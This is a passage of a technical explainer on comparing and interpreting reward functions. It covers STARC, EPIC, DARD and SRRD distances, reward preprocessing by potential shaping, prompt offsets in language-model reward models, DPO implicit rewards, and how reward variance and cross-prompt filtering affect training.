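Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that remove this difference as well. The name stands for Standardised Reward Comparison. Their simplest standard form, Value-Adjusted Levelling, is the formula from the corridor averaged over the next state:

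C(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) − V(s)],

where V is the value function of any fixed reference policy. The average reward for a bus ride is 9 under both of the commuter's rewards, so both have the same standard form. A STARC distance then divides each form by its size and measures how far apart the results are. The size and the distance can each use any of several standard measures.

A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues also prove that the distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on regret. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the average returns of a policy π under the two rewards, and let range(J₁) be the gap between the best and worst policies under the first. Suppose we switch from any policy π₁ to any policy π₂ that is at least as good under the second reward.

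A distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that every change of this kind satisfies

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × range(J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

A small distance then guarantees that improving a policy under the second reward cannot do much harm under the first. A distance is complete if there is also a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, at least one change of this kind causes a loss of at least

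L × range(J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

A large distance then guarantees that some harmful change exists. The definition also requires a distance of zero between two rewards that each rank all policies equally. All STARC distances are sound and complete. Any two distances with both properties are within constant factors of each other, so the choice of reference policy can change the numbers in the corridor only within fixed limits. The constants depend on the environment, and the proofs assume finitely many states and actions.

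Soundness covers every pair of policies, whereas EPIC's original bound covers only the best policies. The difference matters when training stops early. Suppose the agent starts at A and stays there 95 percent of the time at each step, but walks straight to G once it leaves. Its average return is 0.28 under the original reward and −6.55 under the penalty on steps left. If it paced between A and B forever instead, the returns would be 0 and −4.74. Training on the penalty could therefore move the agent from the first policy to the second, even though both rewards have the same best policy. Its return under the original reward would then fall from 0.28 to 0, out of a possible 0.81.

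### What EPIC and DARD do not guarantee

Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC is not sound in any environment. They take two rewards that rank policies in opposite orders, make both very small, and add the same large S′-redistribution to each. In the commuter's town, suppose cycling and walking to the stop both earn 0. One reward gives 100.1 for an on-time ride and −399.9 for a late one, and the other gives 99.9 and −400.1. The ride averages 0.1 under the first reward and −0.1 under the second, so the best policy under one is the worst under the other. But the EPIC distance between them is close to zero because their numbers are almost identical.

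This does not contradict EPIC's own regret bound, because the two results measure regret differently. Choosing wrongly in this town loses the commuter 0.09 in reward, which is tiny next to rewards in the hundreds but is all the commuter could gain or lose. Skalse and colleagues argue that the share of the possible gain matters in practice, not the absolute amount. That is convincing when the environment is known, but EPIC's answer is easier to defend when it is unknown, because the two rewards lead to different choices only if the bus is on time on between 79.98 and 80.02 percent of days.

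EPIC is not complete either, whether or not the environment is known. In one example, only one action in one state is rewarded, and it leads to one of two next states. The first reward gives 1 for one next state and 0.1 for the other, and the second reward swaps these numbers. However likely each next state is, the action always gets a positive reward, so policies score higher under both rewards if they take it sooner and more often. The two rewards therefore put all policies in the same order in every environment, but the EPIC distance between them is above zero.

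Skalse and colleagues prove that DARD is not complete in some environments. In their example, the agent visits three states in a fixed cycle. Two rewards are zero for every possible transition and differ only for impossible ones, so every policy earns zero under both, yet the DARD distance between them is positive. Whether DARD is sound remains open, because nobody has proved an upper bound on its regret or shown that none exists. The last term of the DARD transformation depends on s and s′ together, so the transformed reward may not be a shaped version of the original, and applying the transformation twice can give a different result from applying it once.

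Skalse and colleagues tested how much these differences matter by comparing 49,152 pairs of random rewards in randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions. They tried 223 ways of measuring the distance between rewards and checked how closely each tracked the regret of the best policies. With the same measures of size and distance throughout, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for Value-Adjusted Levelling with a random reference policy. Value-Adjusted Levelling beat EPIC's standard form in 40 of the 42 combinations of size and distance measures. The choice of measures also had a large effect, and one combination reduced the correlation for EPIC's form to 0.052. The environments were small and random, so the size of STARC's lead may be different in realistic tasks.

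In larger environments, researchers have to estimate the distances by sampling. Skalse and colleagues did this for a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target, where the distance can again range from 0 to 2. The estimated distance from the true reward was 1.71 for its negative, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.26 for a reward with an additional, less important target. For a shaped version of the true reward it was 0.90, although the correct distance is 0. Skalse and colleagues suspect this happens because the calculation turns every sampling error into a positive contribution. The order of the four rewards was right, but someone who saw only the 0.90 estimate would probably have concluded that the shaped reward was wrong.

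Skalse and Abate use STARC distances to measure the errors that a wrong model of the demonstrator causes in an inferred reward.

### When the data cover few transitions

A recorded data set often contains only a small share of the transitions that a standard form averages over. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a 10 × 10 grid, which has at least 10,000 combinations of start, action and destination. An agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them.

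Missing transitions distort EPIC because the usual estimate adds up the rewards in the data and divides by the number of rewards that full coverage would provide. Nyanhongo and colleagues illustrate this with eight states and a reward of 1 for every transition, shaped by random potentials of up to 20 in size. All the shaped rewards are equivalent, so a given transition should have the same standard value each time. It did in 1,000 simulations with complete data. The standard deviation of the value rose to 2.84 when 33 percent of transitions were missing and 7.36 when 77 percent were missing, compared with an original reward of only 1.

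Their alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), averages over the transitions that the data are likely to contain:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)].

S₁ and S₂ are the states that follow s′ and s. S₃ stands for all the starting states in the data, and S₄ for the states that follow them. The terms up to R(S₃, A, S₄) remove the potentials of s and s′, as in EPIC, but leave the potentials of S₁ to S₄, because these four groups of states can differ. The remaining terms cancel those potentials using S₅ and S₆, the states that follow S₁ and S₂. Only the last two terms pair states that may not follow one another, but the data usually contain at least some of those transitions.

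Nyanhongo and colleagues tested SRRD in seven settings, including grid worlds, the video game StarCraft II and MIMIC-IV, a set of hospital records. In one test they inferred rewards from the behaviour of different agents and used the distances between rewards to identify which agent each one came from. They report that SRRD outperformed EPIC and DARD when data were sparse. Like EPIC and DARD, SRRD does not remove S′-redistribution, so it would still treat the commuter's two equivalent rewards as different.

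Nyanhongo and colleagues chose not to use STARC because it needs a value function. They argue that computing one can take about as much work as training a policy, which these distances are meant to avoid. Skalse and colleagues think their distances take little computation, since the reference policy stays fixed and can simply choose actions at random. Evaluating a fixed policy is generally easier than finding the best one, but in large environments it still requires training a network, whose errors affect the distance.

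### Training against a set of possible rewards

Standard forms have also been used in training. In reward-robust reinforcement learning, the designer does not trust the reward and specifies a set of plausible alternatives. An algorithm called the adversary searches the set for the reward under which the agent does worst, and the agent learns to do as well as possible in that worst case.

Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) observe in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* that such a set usually contains many rewards that differ only by potential shaping. In their example, an agent has two actions that lead to the same next state, with rewards r₁ and r₂, each between 0 and 1. Shaping adds the same number to both, so only the difference Δ = r₁ − r₂ affects which action is better. The square of possible pairs therefore reduces to a line. The standard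 member of each class could be (Δ, 0) or (Δ/2, −Δ/2), and the choice between them is arbitrary.

Unlike an ideal adversary, a real one has to estimate its progress from a limited number of trials. Liu and colleagues argue that noise in these estimates makes it waste effort moving between equivalent rewards, which put the policies in the same order. Restricting the search to one reward from each equivalence class prevents this. They prove that the restriction leaves every policy's worst-case return unchanged, and they report higher returns and faster learning than standard robust methods on their benchmarks.

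Liu and colleagues set the potential of the starting state to zero. The proof depends on this convention, although comparisons between policies do not need it. Shaping changes the return of every policy by the same constant, which does not affect the choice of an agent with one reward. An adversary, however, chooses between rewards, and each may have a different constant. In the example, both rewards can be 0, so the worst-case return from this step is 0 whatever the agent does. If the designer replaced each pair with (Δ, 0) and changed nothing else, the worst case would be −1 for the first action and 0 for the second, and the agent would avoid the first action for no good reason. Setting the starting potential to zero prevents this because any change to the first reward is then offset by changes to later ones.

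## Simplifying a learned reward before looking at it

A standard form can show that two rewards are equivalent, but someone with only one learned reward and no true reward to compare it with still has to read it. In 2020, Michaud and colleagues tried this with tools developed for other neural networks. The closest earlier work they knew of was by Russell and Santos, who in 2019 fitted decision trees to a reward function and examined the trees. A simplified copy like this can leave out the flaw an inspector is looking for, so Michaud and colleagues examined the learned network directly.

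### Which pixels matter to a reward

The researchers used gradient saliency maps, which show how strongly the reward responds to a small change in each pixel, and occlusion maps, which show how much the reward changes when one region of the picture is blurred. Both kinds of map show which parts of the picture the network uses, but not how it uses them. To find out how, the researchers made counterfactual inputs, which are pictures edited by hand to test a specific guess. They also tried several more elaborate methods, such as Shapley values, which performed poorly.

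In the grid experiment with the hidden goal block, gradient maps first suggested that the network's output depended on whether a block was visible. The true rule requires finding the block in the picture from before the step, but the network relied almost entirely on the picture from after it. The researchers confirmed this dependence with edited pictures. When they added many goal blocks, the output was a large negative number, although the correct answer was 1.

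They then studied two Atari games, Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, and Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine. The true reward was 1 when the player scored and 0 otherwise. In Breakout, the reward network's output depended most consistently on the ball's position. In Seaquest, it depended on the score display, which updates as soon as the player scores, so the network could predict the reward from a change in the digits. Breakout updates its display one step too late for this to work.

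Hiding the display left the Breakout outputs unchanged but made the Seaquest outputs much noisier. The table gives the true returns of policies trained with and without the display. The reward networks were always trained with the display visible.

| Game | Display | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward | Learned as share of true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Visible | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
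| Breakout | Hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest | Visible | 1746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest | Hidden | 934 | 540 | 58% |

Seaquest's learned reward performed better relative to the true reward after losing its main source of information. Each figure appears to come from a single trained policy, so the exact shares may mean little. Still, the figures show that a reward's outputs can change greatly without ruining the policy.

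Michaud and colleagues concluded that rewards may need different tools from policies. A policy outputs action probabilities, so a change in its outputs is a change in behaviour. Rescaling a reward changes its outputs without affecting behaviour. But swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states can change the numbers only slightly and still send the agent to a different state. Existing tools treat all changes in output as equally important, so they flag many that don't matter. The researchers suggested building new tools on a measure such as EPIC. They also warned that their methods could create a false sense of security, because the maps may not reveal a flaw.

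### Searching for a simpler equivalent

Jenner and Gleave proposed removing the irrelevant differences first and using the visual tools afterwards. Their method, reward preprocessing, takes a learned reward r and searches all the rewards equivalent to it for the one that is easiest to read:

r′ = argmin J(r̂), over all r̂ equivalent to r.

Here J is a cost that should be low for readable rewards, and argmin means the reward with the lowest cost.

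The user first decides which rewards count as equivalent. Jenner and Gleave chose potential shaping alone because it preserves the best policies even if the environment changes. They left out rescaling because their plots work for rewards of any scale. They mention S′-redistribution as an option for a reward used in only one environment.

The next choice is the cost. A reward is often easy to read if it is zero on most steps, but gradient descent cannot minimise a simple count of nonzero steps, and noise means that a learned reward is rarely exactly zero anywhere. Jenner and Gleave therefore used

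J_sparse(r) = E[f(r(s, a, s′))],

where f(x) is either |x|, which gives the L1 cost, or log(1 + |x|). The average E is over a chosen set of transitions. Their alternative is a smoothness cost, which is low when consecutive rewards are similar:

J_smooth(r) = E[f(r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) − r(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₂))].

A reader can then follow the trend without studying each number. Jenner and Gleave don't claim that either cost function captures readability in general. They recommend preparing a version of the reward for each of several cost functions and letting the user choose.

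The third step is to train a potential Φ_θ, where θ stands for its adjustable parameters, by gradient descent on

J(r′_θ), with r′_θ(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ_θ(s′) − Φ_θ(s).

The training changes only the potential. It needs the learned reward's outputs but not its internals, so the method works with any kind of reward model. The last step is to plot r′_θ in place of r.

### What became readable

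Jenner and Gleave first tested the method on 10 × 10 grids with hand-written rewards. The Goal reward is 1 on one corner square and 0 everywhere else, and the Path reward favours a particular diagonal route to the goal. They made three shaped versions of each, using as the potential the distance to the goal in grid steps, the negative of that distance, or random numbers. They plotted every possible move as a coloured triangle and every option to stay put as a circle. The shaped rewards were hard to interpret in these plots, especially those with random potentials, but preprocessing recovered something close to the original in each case. This worked even for the Path reward, which is not sparse, because its shaped versions scored still higher on the objective that preprocessing minimises.

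The researchers then learned rewards for the same grids from synthetic data, using either comparisons made according to the true reward or, with AIRL, demonstrations from an expert policy. Preprocessing helped much less with these rewards. The comparison reward stayed very noisy, though the goal square tended to stand out a little more after preprocessing. The AIRL reward was even further from the true one, and shaping could not remove the difference.

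Their last environment was mountain car, a standard test where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. It has infinitely many transitions, so they plotted the reward over time during five expert episodes. They learned two rewards from a simulated labeller's comparisons of short fragments. The labeller used the true reward for one and a version shaped by the optimal value function for the other, to imitate people who give credit for progress. Preprocessing made both curves simpler, especially the shaped one, though some noise remained in both. The sparsity cost worked better than the smoothness cost.

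### Whether the remaining noise is error

Jenner and Gleave infer that the remaining noise reflects real errors in the learned rewards. They argue that if a learned reward were only a shaped version of the true one, preprocessing should have made it simple, as it did for the hand-written rewards.

A poor search for the potential could also leave noise behind, but this is unlikely in the grids. When each square has its own potential, the L1 cost is convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally optimal. The same procedure had cleaned up the random shaping. A poor search is harder to rule out for mountain car, where a small neural network usually had to represent the potential. In a check with three shaped versions of the true reward, preprocessing recovered the original, up to a constant, for the two simplest potentials. For the most complex potential, it made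 the reward much simpler but did not fully restore it, and the L1 cost appeared to do worse than the logarithmic cost. Some of what remains in the learned mountain-car rewards could therefore be shaping that the search failed to remove.

Potential shaping may also be too narrow a class. A 10 × 10 grid has 360 moves between neighbouring squares and 100 ways of staying put, so its reward has 460 entries, but preprocessing can adjust only 100 potentials. If every entry contained independent noise of the same size, even a perfect search would remove on average only 100/460, or 22 percent, of the squared noise. Almost any noisy reward will therefore still look noisy after preprocessing, whether or not the noise affects behaviour. For example, no potential can remove the harmless penalty of 100 for stepping left in the corridor.

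Allowing a larger class of changes would remove more of these differences. Skalse and Abate construct a standard form that removes S′-redistribution as well as potential shaping. This would not help in mountain car, where each action has only one possible outcome, so there is nothing to redistribute. Allowing every change that preserves the optimal policy would remove more noise, but Jenner and Gleave point out that the simplified reward might then lead to different behaviour from the learned one if the environment changed.

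The remaining noise is thus good evidence that the learned grid rewards are not shaped copies of the true ones. It is not good evidence that policies trained on them would be bad, and it does not show that the algorithm learned something wrong from the demonstrations. The grid plots weight all transitions equally, including many that an expert heading for the goal would never make. On those transitions, an AIRL reward reflects the algorithm more than the demonstrations. The noise may still be harmful, since new policies trained on AIRL rewards did badly in the maze experiments by Gleave and colleagues.

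### When the simplest version hides the goal

Preprocessing can also produce a reward that is simple but misleading. Neither study tested the four-state corridor, so the figures below come from a new calculation that applies the cost functions to it. The table shows the original reward and three equivalent versions, each the simplest by one measure. All six steps have equal weight, and Φ(G) is zero.

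| Step | Original | Lowest L1 cost | Lowest sum of squares | Smoothest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 0 | 0 | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| B → C | 0 | 0 | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| C → G | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.11 |
| B → A | 0 | −0.171 | −0.10 | −0.11 |
| C → B | 0 | −0.19 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| A → A (stay) | 0 | −0.081 | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| Total absolute size | 1 | 0.442 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

The second column is the advantage form from the comparison of standard forms. Its total absolute size is 0.171 + 0.19 + 0.081 = 0.442, against 1 for the original, and no potential gives a lower total. Minimising the L1 cost would therefore replace the designer's single reward for reaching G with three small penalties for not making progress. Entering G would get 0, like any other step to the right. The logarithmic cost is also lower for the advantage form, at 0.41 against 0.69 for the original.

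The original has one nonzero reward and the advantage form has three, so the original is sparser by a direct count. The L1 penalty is only a substitute for that count, and it can be lower for several small numbers than for one large one.

The result depends on the length of the corridor. With n states before G, the total absolute size of the advantage form is 1 + γ − 2γⁿ, while the original stays at 1. The advantage form has the lower total when γⁿ⁻¹ is above one half, that is, when reaching G is still worth more than half its full reward to an agent starting from the far end. With γ = 0.9, this is true for up to seven states, and from eight states on the original has the smallest L1 norm. With γ = 0.99, it is true for up to 69 states. Preprocessing can therefore make the same kind of task look like reaching a goal when the corridor is long, but like avoiding mistakes when it is short.

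The smoothest version is even less informative. A potential of 10/9 in every state except G turns each of the six rewards into −1/9, so the smoothness cost is zero. The best policy is still to walk to G, because the episode ends there and the penalties stop. Someone who knows that the episode ends at G could correctly read the reward as "finish quickly", but a plot of the rewards alone would be a single colour.

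Jenner and colleagues proved that, for a given choice of transition weights, every class of rewards related by potential shaping contains exactly one with the lowest weighted sum of squares. In this version, the total reward for leaving each state before G equals the total discounted reward for arriving there. The version is useful for comparing rewards because it is unique and its calculation leaves out impossible transitions. In the corridor, it reduces the reward for reaching G to 0.05, which is smaller in size than any of the penalties.

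All four versions correctly describe the same preferences over policies. Each makes a different fact easy to see, and a cost function cannot determine which fact the designer had in mind. Showing several versions side by side, as Jenner and Gleave recommend, at least warns readers that the choice of cost affects what they see. No version shows how easily an agent could learn from the original reward, so a policy trained on the original may perform worse than the simplified plot suggests.

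### Later work

Both studies were workshop papers, and few researchers have built on them directly. The 2025 survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites only Jenner and Gleave for turning a reward into an equivalent but more readable form, and lists interpreting reward models as a direction for future research.

Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, instead present a reward by showing the user two short trajectories that start in the same state, with the average reward of each. They tested this on a reward learned with AIRL in a grid where a player rescues people from a burning building. In place of human users, they trained a neural network on the explanations and measured how well it predicted the rewards of unseen trajectories. The explanations improved its predictions, but the predictions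 were still not accurate.

Comparing such pairs does not remove potential shaping, because the two courses can end in different states. In the shaped corridor, comparing a pair of single steps from B would make the reward seem to favour retreat. Preprocessing the reward first could reduce this problem, and Jenner and Gleave present their method as a complement to other tools.

Some plots show how uncertain a learned reward is or how similar it is to others. *MAVRL* (2026) plots the mean and variance of inferred rewards on 10 × 10 grids, using colour for the mean and size for the certainty. It rescales the rewards for the plots, but this doesn't remove any shaping. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) draws a map in which each point is a whole reward function and similar rewards lie close together. The map can show whether repeated training runs produce similar rewards, but it doesn't show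 what those rewards are.

Nobody appears to have published a test of Jenner and Gleave's preprocessing on a large language-model reward model. Most work on those models examines their internal features or their responses to edited text. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model with sparse internal features, which let users trace scores to a small number of them. Jenner and Gleave instead wanted the rewards themselves to be sparse.

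Nadaf split the scores of two reward models into exact sums of contributions from their internal components. He then measured how much the score changed when he swapped a component's activity between the preferred and rejected responses. The average rank correlation between the contributions and these changes was −0.26 for the Skywork model and −0.03 for ArmoRM, so a component's contribution was a poor guide to how much the score depended on it.

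In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to explain why a reward model scores one response above another. To check an explanation, they add the behaviour it names to the lower-scoring response and remove it from the higher-scoring one, then see whether the scores move as predicted. This is a counterfactual test, like the one Michaud and colleagues ran with edited pictures, and rescaling the reward would not affect it. For one reward model, training on the results of these checks raised the share of explanations that passed both the addition and removal tests from 32 to 48 percent.

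Some work changes the reward for other purposes. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues find biases towards length, flattery and overconfidence in five language-model reward models and propose a correction that developers can apply after training. The correction is useful only if it changes which responses score higher, but preprocessing must never change this. *Length Value Model* (2026) considers potential shaping for language models as a way to give more frequent feedback during training. Its potential is a prediction related to the remaining length of a response, so the shaping adds rewards at intermediate steps, whereas preprocessing would try to remove them.

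Sparsity and smoothness are properties of a series of rewards. A typical language-model reward model gives one score to a whole response, so there is no series within the response to simplify.

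## A language-model reward model and its prompt offsets

Standard training of a language-model reward model fixes only the differences between scores for the same prompt. For a prompt x, the labeller sees two responses and prefers y₊ to y₋. Under the Bradley–Terry model, training minimises the average of

−log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)).

Suppose a developer adds a number c(x), called the prompt offset, to the score of every response y to a prompt x. The offset cancels when one response's score is subtracted from another's, so the loss is the same for r(x, y) and r(x, y) + c(x), for any function c. Even unlimited comparisons between responses to the same prompt therefore cannot determine c.

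Suppose a reward model gives scores of 2 and 1 to two responses to one prompt, and scores of −3 and −5 to two responses to another. The table shows the effect of adding 6 to both scores for the second prompt.

| Response | Original score | New score | Chance that labellers prefer it to the other response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, better | 2 | 2 | 73% |
| Prompt 1, worse | 1 | 1 | 27% |
| Prompt 2, better | −3 | 3 | 88% |
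| Prompt 2, worse | −5 | 1 | 12% |

Both sets of scores predict the same preferences, but a response to prompt 2 has the highest score in the new set. A developer who keeps the two highest-scoring responses of the four would keep both responses to prompt 1 under the original scores, and the better response to each prompt under the new ones. If prompt 2 were about a religion, the comparisons would not support the conclusion that the reward model is hostile to it, though someone who saw only the original scores might think so.

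### From prompts to tokens

The prompt offset is a form of potential shaping. The whole response counts as a single action that ends the episode, so shaping adds only −Φ(x) to its score. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that prompt offsets and potential shaping are exactly the same in this one-step setting. Comparing responses to the same prompt is like comparing full courses through the corridor that all start at A.

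A language model writes its response one token at a time, and *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) treats each token as a step. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. The chosen token determines the next state, so S′-redistribution plays no part. The paper uses no discounting, so γ = 1. As in the corridor, the intermediate potentials cancel and leave only −Φ(x), so every response to x loses the same amount, however long it is.

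The shaping can still change the reward of each token. Suppose the prompt is "Is a whale a fish?" and the reward model gives 2 to "No, it's a mammal" and 1 to the vaguer "No, it's an animal". The table shows three token-level rewards that differ only by potential shaping. For simplicity, it treats the last two words of each response as one token.

| Token | All reward at the end | Reward moved to "No," | Reward moved to "it's" |
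|---|---|---|---|
| No, | 0 | 2 | −3 |
| it's | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| a mammal | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| an animal | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Total for "No, it's a mammal" | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total for "No, it's an animal" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A reader of the first version would conclude that only the ending matters. In the second, the response seems to earn credit for saying "No", and in the third, "No" seems to be a mistake and "it's" the best part of the answer. We cannot tell which version is right by comparing whole responses.

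In text, every way of dividing a fixed total reward among the tokens is potential shaping. Only one sequence of tokens leads to any partial response, so its potential can always account for what the earlier tokens gained or lost. In the corridor, different routes could lead to the same state, so fewer ways of dividing the reward were potential shaping.

The difference between the two whole responses is 1 in every version. The difference between "a mammal" and "an animal" also stays the same, because both follow the same words and end the response. More generally, shaping doesn't change a token's advantage, although the advantage depends on how the policy would continue the response.

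*RED* (2024) uses this freedom to spread a whole-response reward over the tokens, and justifies the method on the grounds that potential shaping preserves the optimal policy. The per-token rewards can provide feedback during the response, but they do not show which tokens the labellers liked.

### The implicit reward of direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a language model on preference pairs without first training a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive it from the usual goal of KL-regularised training, which is to maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy π and the reference model. In this formula, β is the strength of the penalty and not the labeller's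 reliability. The best policy is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives

β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = r(x, y) − β log Z(x).

The left-hand side is DPO's implicit reward. It equals r minus β log Z(x), an offset that depends only on the prompt. DPO can therefore use the implicit reward in place of r in the Bradley–Terry loss and adjust the policy directly.

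Rafailov and his co-authors prove that a prompt offset does not change this best policy. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, each class of rewards that differ only by a prompt offset has a member that can be written as an implicit reward. For that member, the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses is 1.

In the example with two prompts, let β = 1 and suppose the reference model produces each response half the time. The implicit rewards are 0.38 and −0.62 for the first prompt and 0.57 and −1.43 for the second, whether or not someone has added 6. The offset is no longer arbitrary, but it depends on the reference model. If that model instead produced the better response to prompt 2 in 90 percent of cases, the implicit rewards for prompt 2 would be 0.09 and −1.91. The better response to prompt 1 would then have the highest score of the four, even though the labellers'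 preferences had not changed.

An implicit reward measures how much more often the trained model produces a response than the reference model does. A response can have a low implicit reward because the reference model was already good at that prompt.

The choice of offset can affect how well training works even when it does not change the best policy. According to Rafailov and colleagues, leaving out the term β log Z(x) in ordinary reinforcement learning can make the estimated gradients noisy and training unstable. Earlier developers dealt with this by subtracting the score of a human-written response to the same prompt.

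The 2024 paper extends the result to single tokens. If V is the optimal value function, including the penalty, the implicit reward of a token is

β log[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s).

This is the token's reward after shaping with V as the potential, like the corridor's ideal potential. DPO thus picks one way to divide the credit among tokens. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) interprets these numbers as each token's contribution to the response, and cautions that their accuracy depends on the quality of the training data. But other divisions fit the same preferences, so even perfect preference data would support this interpretation only under DPO's convention.

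### What each use tolerates

Whether a prompt offset matters depends on what a developer does with the scores. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) lists the uses it affects. The table combines that list with two other changes. "Yes" means the use gives the same result after the change.

| Use | Adding a prompt offset | Multiplying all scores by a positive constant | Applying a different increasing function for each prompt |
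|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best of n responses to a prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| KL-regularised training with β fixed | Yes | No | No |
| Ranking models by average score on the same prompts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keeping the top-scoring share of responses to many prompts | No | Yes | No |
| Accepting every response above a fixed threshold | No | No | No |

Choosing the best of n responses depends only on the order of their scores, while KL-regularised training also depends on the differences between them. With β = 1 and a reference model that produces two responses equally often, scores of 2 and 1 lead to a policy that gives the higher-scoring response 73 percent of the time. Doubling the scores raises this to 88 percent, as does halving β. Lamparth and colleagues point out that two reward models can therefore rank every pair of responses identically and still produce different policies.

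When a developer filters responses across many prompts by their scores, applying one increasing function to all the scores doesn't change which responses pass, but adding a different offset for each prompt can.

Prompt offsets can also affect measurements of a reward model's biases. Lamparth and colleagues describe a common measure that finds the combination of features, such as length and flattery, that best predicts the scores. Suppose one prompt has responses of 100 and 200 words, another has responses of 500 and 600 words, and all four score 0. Adding 4 to both scores for the second prompt raises the measured effect of length from zero to 0.67 points per 100 words. Yet length still doesn't affect the score within either prompt, and the best policy is unchanged. Lamparth and colleagues propose a version of the measure that ignores prompt offsets.

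Unlike a prompt offset, a correction for length can change the reward gap between two responses to the same prompt, because the responses can differ in length. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a Skywork reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. The penalties shortened the responses but also made the model express more confidence and give fewer correct answers on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Without a penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

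### Why equally accurate reward models train policies differently

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs that it ranks correctly. Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the score differences, which affects both the final policy and the speed of training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the effect on speed. It focuses on reward variance, which measures how spread out the scores are across the current policy's likely responses. This variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses drawn from the policy for the same prompt. Adding a prompt offset doesn't change the variance, but multiplying every score by k multiplies the variance by k².

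Policy-gradient training, the usual method, makes a response more likely if it scores better than the policy's other responses. If all the likely responses have almost the same score, the policy barely changes. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the reward variance. This bound applies to the true reward as well as the learned one.

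For example, suppose there are three possible responses, A, B and C, from best to worst. The policy produces A and B about half the time each and C once in a million times.

| Response | First reward model | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 1 |
| B | 0.01 | −1 |
| C | −1 | 0 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Reward variance | 0.000026 | 1.0 |

The first reward model is perfectly accurate, but its only large reward difference involves a response the policy almost never gives. The theorem's minimum training time is about 34 times as long for this model as for the second. A minimum for the first model does not prove that the second trains quickly, so Razin and colleagues prove a separate result for simplified policies that store an independent number for each response. For any such starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model trains it arbitrarily more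 slowly than another reward model that ranks nearly every pair of responses wrongly.

The best reward model also depends on the starting policy. If the policy mostly produced B and C, the first reward model would quickly steer it away from C, while the second would score C above B. In experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that training on a learned reward could work better than on the true one when the learned reward had a higher variance.

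### Selecting responses across prompts

Developers also use reward models to filter training data, for instance by generating responses to many prompts and keeping the ones that score highest overall. Which responses they keep depends on the prompt offsets. Benchmarks that compare responses to the same prompt do not test these offsets. Poolwise, a protocol for testing this use, pools the responses to all the prompts, keeps a fixed share with the highest scores, and measures their average quality with separate labels. It also reports accuracy within prompts.

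The main test used 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a public data set in which people rated each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. Each prompt had four responses, and the protocol kept the top 30 percent, or 454 of 1,512. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored the responses with six open reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Three had learned from preference pairs and three from ratings of individual responses.

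To centre the scores, they then generated twelve new responses to each prompt with two small language models and subtracted the average reward-model score of these from the score of each of the four original responses. Centring does not change the order of responses to the same prompt, so any change in the selected set comes from comparisons between prompts.

Responses selected with the original scores had an average helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection and 3.73 for the best possible selection. Centring lowered the average for all six models, by 0.066 to 0.333 points, and each 95 percent confidence interval for the change was entirely below zero.

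| Reward model | Learned from | Share of selection replaced | Average rating of responses removed | Average rating of responses added | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Pairs | 50% | 3.31 | 2.65 | −0.333 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Pairs | 50% | 3.24 | 2.71 | −0.264 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | Pairs | 38% | 3.15 | 2.76 | −0.148 |
| URM-8B | Ratings | 31% | 3.27 | 2.79 | −0.150 |
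| ArmoRM-8B | Ratings | 28% | 3.30 | 2.84 | −0.128 |
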